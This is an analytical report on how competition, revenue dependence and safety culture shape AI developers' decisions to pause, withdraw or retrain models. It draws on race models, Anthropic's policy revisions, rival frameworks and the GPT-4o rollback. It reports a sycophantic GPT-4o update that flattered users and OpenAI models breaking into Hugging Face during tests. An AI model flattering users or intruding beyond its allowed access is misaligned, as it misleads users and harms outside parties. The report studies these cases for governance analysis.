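Suppose another year of progress would raise a firm's profits by 8%, while development at the present frontier carries a 3% yearly chance of disaster. The firm will continue. Once the risk reaches 8%, it would rather stop, even if its rival had already stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than this, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and also prefer to stop. Competition still takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would have.

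If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, cooperation can collapse. Neither expects the other to respond in time, and both may race until disaster is certain. If they learn somewhat faster, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second and waits for confirmation, so they overshoot the limit.

Whether firms stop also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In the version where both firms would already prefer to stop together, low trust always leads to disaster. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. At high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at intermediate trust, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

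This qualifies the earlier result from Armstrong and colleagues that knowing how capable a rival is increases the danger. Knowing that a rival has stopped, which Fudenberg and Koh study, usually reduces it. Announcing a pause and announcing a record test score may therefore have opposite effects on other developers' caution.

The newer model also fits the industry imperfectly. Real pauses have lasted weeks and then ended, and outsiders learn of them mainly from the company itself, sometimes after the fact. The two firms in the model both know how large the risk is, whereas real rivals disagree about it. The model places the danger in development, not use, so it applies to pausing but not to withdrawal. Like the threshold model, it leaves out harm to people outside the firms, so even the upper limit may be far beyond what the public would accept. There are also more than two serious developers,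 though Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the limit extends to more firms.

Other models are more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second removes so much of the value of waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry with a fixed pool of resources puts more of them into speed when it is split among more firms. None of these models has been tested against real pauses, so they are more useful for identifying what would make a pause easier or harder than for estimating how likely one is.

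### Anthropic's promise to pause

Developers have also addressed race pressure in writing. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

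The first version of Anthropic's promise, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the American government to act.

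Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

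The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which the old policy would have required at a higher level. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

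An appendix on competitors contains three conditional commitments:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
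- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay in that case, because it would have no significant lead and could not show that all its rivals were safe. The company gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

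The conditions also apply only to very advanced systems. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A less capable model could still be dangerous, for example by helping someone attack computer networks, without triggering either promise to delay.

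Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic might pause even where the appendix does not require it, and the July text says it "would strongly consider" doing so. Later in April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have powers over the company's board, the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, narrowed the test for a highly capable model. The test based on the pace of progress would not be met if AI were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it by as much. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance, as it had previously promised.

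None of these revisions restored a firm promise to pause, but there is one procedural check on using rivals as an excuse. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive needs the explicit agreement of the board and the trust to approve the risk report.

### How other developers' clauses compare

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all took account of competitors in frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April, does so in the most detail. If a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective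 than the rival.

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. In its Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, Meta undertook to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. A model would not meet that condition if a competitor's model already offered the same help.

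| Developer | What rivals must do to change the company's duties | Effect on a pause | Limits on using the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Fall well behind, or all show strong safety | Creates a duty to delay that would not otherwise exist | Board and trust must approve if comparison with rivals is a major reason to proceed |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Reach a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards | Could lower the safeguards needed to end a halt | Confirmation, public notice, no meaningful rise in risk, stronger protection than the rival |
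| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Leaves it uncertain whether the company would act | None specific to the clause |
| Meta (February 2025) | Already offer a similar dangerous capability | Could remove the reason to stop | None specific to the clause |

OpenAI's clause is the hardest of the four to abuse on paper, because it requires a specific event and a public admission. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions hold, and it would have to compare its own safeguards with those of a company it cannot inspect. Anthropic has the same difficulty and says it will often lack the information to know whether one of its scenarios applies. If OpenAI can't confirm that a rival has been careless, its safeguards stay where they are, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't confirm that its rivals are far behind or safe.

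### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old promise had begun to distort Anthropic's judgment. The company's leaders thought its models might reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had drastic consequences, which gave staff a reason to argue that it hadn't. He also expects that if Anthropic stopped alone, people would consider the company alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in future, but thinks nobody can yet write down the right conditions for one.

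Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine in February 2026 that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

Critics reply that Anthropic's employees had described the policy as binding on the company, and that some people made career decisions on that understanding. If the company can rewrite its promise as it approaches the threshold, the promise does little to restrain it. Critics also dispute the contrast between careful and careless developers, because a company that cites its own carefulness as a reason to match a careless rival's pace becomes less careful by speeding up.

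Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, partly because breaking a clear promise would have brought public scrutiny. A pause would also have been a more credible signal of danger than a published report. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. Invoking the old exception would also have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't.

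The episode is unusually direct evidence of race pressure, because the company itself gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason for rewriting its promise. It is weaker evidence that the pressure was new, because if Williams and Freund were right to doubt the original promise, Anthropic was already unlikely to pause alone and the rewriting mostly made that visible.

### Whether a lone pause would lower the total risk

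Anthropic's argument depends on how other developers respond. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster this year and a careless one has a 5% chance, so the total risk is about 7%. If the careful developer pauses for the year, the total drops to 5%. The pause would make matters worse only if the careless developer's own risk rose above 7%. That could happen if it gained customers and researchers and felt free to take less care, or if it no longer had the careful developer's safety research to copy. But an increase that large is a lot to assume without evidence, especially for a pause of a few weeks.

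If the danger comes only from the most advanced model in the world, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a developer in second place does not lower the risk by stopping. A leader does, but only until the next company catches up, so a three-month lead allows a useful pause of at most three months. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead follows this logic. The time is still valuable if the leader, or a government, uses it to make the next system safer.

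The model by Armstrong and colleagues appears to contradict Anthropic, but it can't be used to settle a dispute about which developer drops out. With µ = 1, full enmity and no information, reducing three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%. However, all the teams have the same values and respond to the same incentives, so a careful team can't leave a careless rival in charge by dropping out.

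Rivals' behaviour hardly matters when the danger is an accident inside one company's computers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and stopping those tests prevented further harm from them whatever other developers were doing. The case against pausing alone is strongest for dangers that any leading developer will soon create anyway.

### Shortened testing and weakened review

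Race pressure can also keep a company from learning that a model needs correction. A company that tests a model for less time may miss the warning that would have led it to pause, withdraw or retrain. A developer that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The best-known reports concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week before its May launch, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled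 having six months, and said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its methods.

Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since software can now run in hours tests that once took people weeks. But automation speeds up only the tests a company already has, and the GPT-4 tester's recollection suggests that some faults take time to find because people have to think of new ways to look for them. For example, none of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy, so running them faster would not have revealed it in GPT-4o. The accounts come largely from unnamed people at a single company, so they can't show how common the practice is.

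Anthropic's record shows how hard such changes are to interpret. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. Anthropic says the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The change could be a relaxation under pressure or a move to better testing.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked for a pattern across Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" for cases where a company keeps its ethics and safety reviewers but they have little practical influence over decisions. He read company policies, public statements and press reports, and coded them for formal review structures, the authority of those structures, competitive pressure, the ability to escalate concerns, and outcomes. He found that reviewers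 at all four companies were prominent in public but mostly advisory, and that their timetables shortened as competition increased. He also found that none of the companies openly rejected ethical review.

The study is weak evidence that competition was the cause. Frimpong did all the coding himself, had no interviews or internal documents, and chose companies partly because they had documented controversies and faced strong competition. He had no company under little competitive pressure for comparison, so he could not tell whether reviewers would have had more influence there. One of his main examples, Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, dates from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT intensified the race. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted the company as an example of the pressure. Frimpong presents the work as a way to develop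 a theory, and it is more useful for that than as a measurement. He suggests where to look inside a company, particularly at whether a reviewer can delay a launch or only advise against it.

### Whether competition can reward caution

Competition might also make developers more careful. Customers prefer suppliers they trust, so a company known for care may win business that a reckless one loses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers some support for this. It models firms that build products on a shared AI provider, and finds that when they compete on safety they invest more in it than would be best for their combined profits. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's original policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, which took cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities. Eleven more companies have adopted safety frameworks,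 which suggests that none of them wanted to look less responsible than the first.

In the same model, the effect of reputation is limited because competition also lowers the firms' profits, leaving less money for safety. Reputational pressure also depends on people being able to see the harm and know who caused it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

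Concern for its reputation should therefore give a company more reason to withdraw or retrain a model than to pause. Users notice a faulty model and its removal, so a prompt withdrawal can earn their trust. They may also notice successful retraining. A company that pauses in time gets little credit because nobody sees the accident it prevented, and one that fails to pause may escape blame because outsiders never learn that it considered pausing. A public promise to pause under stated conditions partly corrects this because outsiders can hold the company to it. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained such a promise, but the company removed it because of competition.

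## Revenue dependence

A developer with no rivals would still lose money if it withdrew a model to correct it. Customers would stop paying for the model, while the developer would still have to pay for chips and its investors would still expect growth. Competition can add to these losses because customers can switch to a rival, but a developer can face either pressure without the other. For example, a developer a year ahead of its rivals may still be short of money.

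Revenue dependence affects decisions to pause development as well as to withdraw or retrain models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money and made spending commitments on the assumption that they will have better models next year. The pressure comes from the income that deployed models earn, the products that customers build on them, spending commitments that assume growth, and the company's valuation, especially before it goes public.

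### Income from models in use

Withdrawing a model threatens current income most directly, and how much a developer loses depends partly on how its customers pay. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 79% of it from customers who pay according to how much they use its Claude models and 21% from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use stop paying as soon as they lose the model they were using, while subscribers have usually already paid for the month.

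Anthropic's usage-based income averaged about $670 million a week over those nine months. A two-week withdrawal to repair a model that brought in half of this income would cost the company about $670 million if customers had no substitute. If they moved three-quarters of the work to an older model at the same price, the loss would be about $170 million.

Older versions lose their appeal quickly, however. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Withdrawing those models would cost the company less than that, since many customers would go back to an older one if they had to. A long pause could also reduce income. After six months without a release, all of Anthropic's models would be in the age group that now brings in less than a fifth of its sales, while its rivals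 would have newer ones. Anthropic would probably have to cut prices too. It reduced the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

Retraining puts a developer's income at risk when the repaired model is less useful or less pleasant to use. A developer can remove a dangerous skill that few customers wanted without losing many sales, but it loses more when it removes a fault that customers enjoy.

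### Products built on a model

A withdrawal can also break the products that business customers built on a model. *Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, lists three ways this hurts the developer. Its reputation suffers because its customers' products failed. It loses income during the outage, and more if customers move to a competitor because they no longer trust the developer or because they need a working model. It may also face legal claims if its contracts did not clearly allow it to withdraw the model.

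O'Brien and colleagues expect these costs to affect a company well before an emergency. The company may spend too little on the tools for restricting a model, or set too high a threshold for using them. It may also expect a less cautious competitor to gain from its withdrawal, at least until that competitor has a serious accident. If freely downloadable models will soon have the same dangerous abilities, a developer may doubt that withdrawing its own model will achieve much.

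Some proposed remedies are ordinary customer service. The developer can offer an earlier model as a substitute, explain why it has reduced access, and compensate customers with money or credit. But a substitute that accepts shorter inputs will break any product that sends long ones, and a customer who has agreed to maintain a backup may never have built it. Retraining can cause similar trouble, because a business that has adjusted its software to a model's behavior may have to adjust it again.

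O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that governments could reward companies for preparing to correct their models, and hold them liable if they fail to withdraw a dangerous one promptly. Another proposal is modeled on shipping, where owners share large losses through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. AI developers could form a similar pool to cover part of the loss when one of them has to withdraw a model.

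In the threshold model, when revenue losses were four times the starting value, the company refused to withdraw its model because withdrawal cost 130 and the harm was 50. If such a pool repaid 80% of the lost revenue, withdrawal would cost 34 and the company would go ahead. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the pool would need rules against free riders. It would also give members less reason to test carefully before release. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that some dangers may be present in models across the industry, so several members might have to withdraw models at once. A pool with only a few members could then run out of money.

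Deciding beforehand when to withdraw a model can also reduce the influence of revenue. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the developer's systems automatically cut off most users after customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. The security team then finds evidence of an apparent hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down completely. Nobody has to weigh the danger against that day's sales, because the company accepted the possible loss when it wrote the plan, when no particular customer was about to lose service.

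### Spending that assumes growth

Developers rent most of their computing power under contracts that last for years. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. One set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

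Fixed costs make a fall in sales much more damaging to profit. Suppose a company earns 100 a week, pays 80 for chips whether it uses them or not, and has other costs of 15 that rise and fall with use. Its profit is 5. If it withdraws a model that accounts for a fifth of its sales, revenue falls to 80 and the other costs fall to 12, but the chips still cost 80, so the company loses 12 a week. If it could also cut its spending on chips by a fifth, it would still make a profit of 4. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends largely on use while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

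These commitments discourage a pause most. The contracts are sized for a much bigger business, which the company expects to build with its next models, and a pause would delay those models. Idle chips are a smaller problem, because a company that stops a training run can often use the chips to serve customers instead. A withdrawal also becomes harder to afford because it reduces the income that pays the bills. Retraining may become slightly easier, since the company can use idle chips it has already paid for at little extra cost.

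Large reserves reduce this pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, out of the $141 billion it had ever raised. Its average monthly revenue in the third quarter would equal about 4% of that reserve. Anthropic could therefore survive the loss of an important model for some weeks, but its commitments would make it unwilling to correct a model long before they left it unable to do so.

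OpenAI is in a weaker position. It has committed to around $750 billion in computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a December 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. It earns less than Anthropic and loses far more money, although it says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter.

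### Valuation and the share offerings

Investors value both companies mainly for what they may earn later. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the value of a business like Anthropic depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm. Any correction that makes future growth look less certain can therefore cost shareholders far more than the sales it interrupts. Anthropic's shares were worth $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading. A 10% fall from that level would remove $180 billion, more than ten times its third-quarter revenue.

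A fall in the share price takes cash from the company only if it is selling shares, but then the loss is immediate. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering (IPO). At a 10% lower price, it would have raised $8.1 billion less, a difference equal to about six weeks of revenue. Investors had already shown that they were sensitive to signs of slower growth. Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, as its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%.

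A developer preparing to sell shares has a reason to avoid a public withdrawal, and a stronger one to avoid a pause, because a pause casts doubt on its next model. Retraining would hurt the sale least if nobody outside the company noticed, so the developer has a reason to prefer a quiet repair even when a withdrawal would be safer. But American securities law holds companies liable for prospectuses that leave out important facts, so a developer that hid a serious fault from investors would take a large legal risk.

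Anthropic submitted and announced a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. OpenAI submitted one on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and has since listed its shares. They rose 17% on the first day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. They later fell below the offer price before climbing to 45% above it. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

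| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion (prospectus) | $10 billion (press report by The Information) |
| Annualized revenue | About $68 billion, at the third-quarter pace | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion at 30 September (prospectus) | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (press report) |
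| Latest valuation | $1.8 trillion after the first day of trading | $1.25 trillion in its latest private financing |
| Share offering | Completed, raising $81 billion | Confidential filing made, listing expected in 2027 |

The figures in the two columns are not equally reliable. Anthropic has published detailed accounts, although quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited, while OpenAI has released only selected numbers. Anthropic's lead is also probably smaller than it looks, because the companies count some sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through certain cloud companies' marketplaces, Anthropic records the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Anthropic's reported loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026 is misleading too, since about $72 billion of it came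 from accounting charges on notes and other financing, whose recorded cost rose with the company's value.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. OpenAI has since missed one. In October it expected annualized revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a person familiar with the matter. Annualized revenue in November was no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Before that, OpenAI had cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was seeking. It now plans to show more advertising in ChatGPT and to launch models for newer markets such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's own framework can require a halt over cybersecurity capabilities, so the company hopes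 to earn more from a capability it may have to restrict. The shortfall is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any safety decision because of it.

Anthropic tried to prepare its shareholders in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering. The filing explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly. It also warns that safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with less careful competitors. Shareholders who bought on those terms would find it harder to complain about a pause. However, thezvi thinks the filing understates how willing the company is to make real sacrifices for safety.

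### How users' approval shaped the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 shows how the wish to please users can affect several decisions about the same model. By late April, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. The April update, which made the model sycophantic, added a reward signal based on users' ratings, fresher data and better use of memory. OpenAI later explained that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

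OpenAI relied on users' approval both to train the model and to test it before launch. Training rewarded the kinds of answers that users had rated highly. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. Because training had already pushed the model toward answers that people liked, it was likely to do well on these measures, which were badly suited to showing that a model pleased users too much.

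The expert testers who sensed that something was off were a more independent check, because they used their own judgment of how the model behaved. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not explicitly included it in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned users with bad intentions. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

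OpenAI began the rollback three days after the update had reached all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users, but it acted quickly once it recognized the problem. It had the previous version ready, users were complaining publicly, and most of them probably lost little by going back.

OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. If OpenAI keeps this promise, testers will have more influence over launch decisions, where users' approval previously prevailed.

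OpenAI's account doesn't mention money. In November 2025, the *New York Times* reporters Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported that people who used the new version in the A/B tests were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. Frequent users are more likely to subscribe, and a large audience helps a company raise money. But people also return to a product because it is useful, so the test result would have looked good even to someone who didn't care about revenue. The case is strong evidence that a measure of popularity outweighed a warning, but weaker evidence that anyone made that choice for financial reasons.

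### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and gave users almost no notice. Many protested, especially people who relied on GPT-4o for companionship or emotional support and found its successor cold. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and the company soon restored it for them.

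OpenAI had removed the model to replace a confusing list of models with one system, not for safety reasons, so restoring it did not mean ignoring a warning. But the episode showed the commercial pressure a developer might face if it withdrew a model over a safety concern. Some users were so attached to the model that OpenAI changed its plans within a day and restored it for paying users. When a model encourages emotional dependence, the developer may need to withdraw it for that reason, but users' attachment also makes withdrawal harder.

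On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It had given two weeks' notice and made its newer models warmer, and with so few people still using GPT-4o, OpenAI had little to lose by withdrawing it. A company that waits for demand to fall before withdrawing a model can avoid most of the loss, but people remain exposed to any danger from the model in the meantime.

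Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that in October 2025, between the return and the retirement, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. In his memo, he set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI had described its aims differently in August, in the post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also said it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. The target for daily users doesn't strictly contradict that post, because a person can visit every day without staying long. But people might also return more often because the model flattered them, so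 OpenAI can't use return visits to tell usefulness from dependence.

### How carmakers time their recalls

A few cases at one company cannot show how often money delays a correction, but carmakers have made thousands of recalls, enough for researchers to look for patterns. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Ujjal Mukherjee and colleagues studied 3,117 recalls in the American car industry between 1966 and 2013. They used the gaps between announcements to identify clusters, then compared the stock market's reaction to the first recall in each cluster with its reaction to the later ones.

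Mukherjee and colleagues found that 73% of recalls came in clusters, which lasted 34 days on average and included about 7.6 recalls after the first. The share price of the company that opened a cluster fell by up to 67% more than the share prices of the companies that followed. They conclude that some companies probably delay a recall until a rival has announced one, so that their own attracts less attention.

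The pattern has other possible explanations. Carmakers share suppliers, so a single bad part can lead several of them to recall cars in the same month. A recall may also prompt regulators and rival engineers to look for the same fault in other cars, in which case the clustering reflects learning. The difference in share prices shows that companies would gain by waiting, but proving that a particular company did wait would require internal documents.

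Another study of the car industry, *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* by Meike Eilert and colleagues (2017), found that companies took longer to recall cars when the problem was more severe. Severe problems call for faster recalls, though they may also take longer to investigate. Delay also hurt share prices, so a company that waited to protect its share price could lower it instead.

The size of these effects is a poor guide to what to expect from AI developers, because their situation differs from that of carmakers. A car recall usually means repairing each vehicle, which makes it more like retraining than withdrawal, whereas an AI developer can switch off a model in a day. American carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, which limits how long they can wait. There are also too few leading AI developers, and too few withdrawals, to test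 whether withdrawals cluster. AI developers may still have the same incentive to wait. The first to admit a type of fault is likely to attract the most attention, so several may know about the same problem and each wait for another to disclose it.

### When a correction pays

Financial pressure can also favour correcting a model, because a faulty one can lead to lawsuits, drive away customers and damage the developer's reputation. Anthropic told its investors that it could be sued over harm from its models, and that a failure to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results. OpenAI already faces such claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI denied that its product had caused his death.

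In the threshold model, liability raises H, the harm the company itself would bear. If courts made the company pay for more of the damage, so that H rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the expected harm would be 150, enough to justify even the withdrawal that cost 130. The effect depends on the company expecting to lose in court. It would be weak for harms that are hard to trace to one model, and for disasters too large for the company to pay for.

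Business customers can also push a developer to correct a model. A bank that has built a service on a model does not want it to leak data or break into other people's computers, and if the bank pays by use, it can cut its spending without waiting for a contract to end. Payment by use means that a developer loses revenue when it withdraws a model, but also that it loses revenue quickly when a model is unreliable. Customers respond strongly to quality. When OpenAI's sales stalled in late 2026, people familiar with the company blamed this largely on the lacklustre debut of its GPT-6.2 model.

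But customers respond only to faults they notice and dislike. They may give a developer a strong reason to fix a model that writes bad code, and almost no reason to fix one that flatters them or could help a stranger attack a power grid. Developers therefore have the weakest commercial reason to correct a model when it endangers people who are not customers.

Organizations also stop AI projects for many reasons unrelated to danger. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of incidents and controversies. Organizations had stopped 85% of these systems after deployment. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases, and complaints or criticism from users, experts and the press played a part in about half. A shortage of money, staff or computing power was a factor in only four.

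Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI, because a database of controversies mostly records systems that caused public trouble. Respondents described 12 projects that their organizations had abandoned, often before deployment, and five that had continued although the respondents thought they should have stopped. Technical difficulties appeared in 14 of these 17 cases, resource constraints and organizational problems in nine each, and ethical concerns in three. In one project that continued, the respondent had warned that the system might invent information, but the client wanted a solution that used AI.

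Organizations sometimes cite cost as the official reason for withdrawing a system that has also caused concern. Stanford researchers withdrew the public demonstration of Alpaca, a language model that critics said could spread misinformation, but a university spokesperson explaining the decision mentioned only the cost of maintaining the demonstration. Some withdrawals are also temporary or limited to one place, and Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases for these reasons. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later continued operations in Pittsburgh.

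The survey is small and its respondents volunteered, so its counts can't show how common each motive is. It also deals mostly with ordinary projects that their owners could drop without endangering the organization, such as a chatbot for public assistance applications. When such a system is expensive and unpopular, the expense and the safety concern are both reasons to stop. A leading developer's main model is also expensive, but its revenue funds the developer's other work.

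## Safety culture

Safety culture affects how much of a warning reaches the people who must weigh it against the revenue or ground to rivals that the company could lose by pausing, withdrawing or retraining a model. Warnings can disappear in ordinary ways, for example when a tester keeps a doubt to herself or a manager cuts a paragraph from a report.

### The path of a warning

A developer corrects a fault only if someone notices and reports it, other people pass the report up, and a person with authority believes it and acts on it. The process can break down at any of these steps.

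Workers can see a warning sign without recognizing what it means. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, they changed clogged air filters for years without connecting the clogging to a leak. At an AI developer, an engineer may see an odd log entry, assume the software has a bug and restart the run. If the company doesn't monitor a run, engineers have no log to check.

Reporting a concern takes time and loses the reporter goodwill, while most of the benefit goes to others. Someone who expects her colleagues to ignore a report or hold it against her has little reason to write one. If she does write it, each manager above her shortens it, and a tester's remark that a model "felt" slightly off is easy to omit from a slide of test scores.

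The GPT-4o warning reached the people who decided on the launch, but they trusted the favorable numbers more. Even a leader who believes a warning may do nothing if no rule requires action and nobody clearly owns the decision. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing top-priority alerts is meant to address this failure to act.

Small losses compound, as in the threshold model. If each of the first four steps removes a tenth of the warning's remaining force, the starting value of 50 falls to 33, so the company retrains the model but neither pauses nor withdraws it. If each step removes an eighth, the value falls to 29 and the company does nothing.

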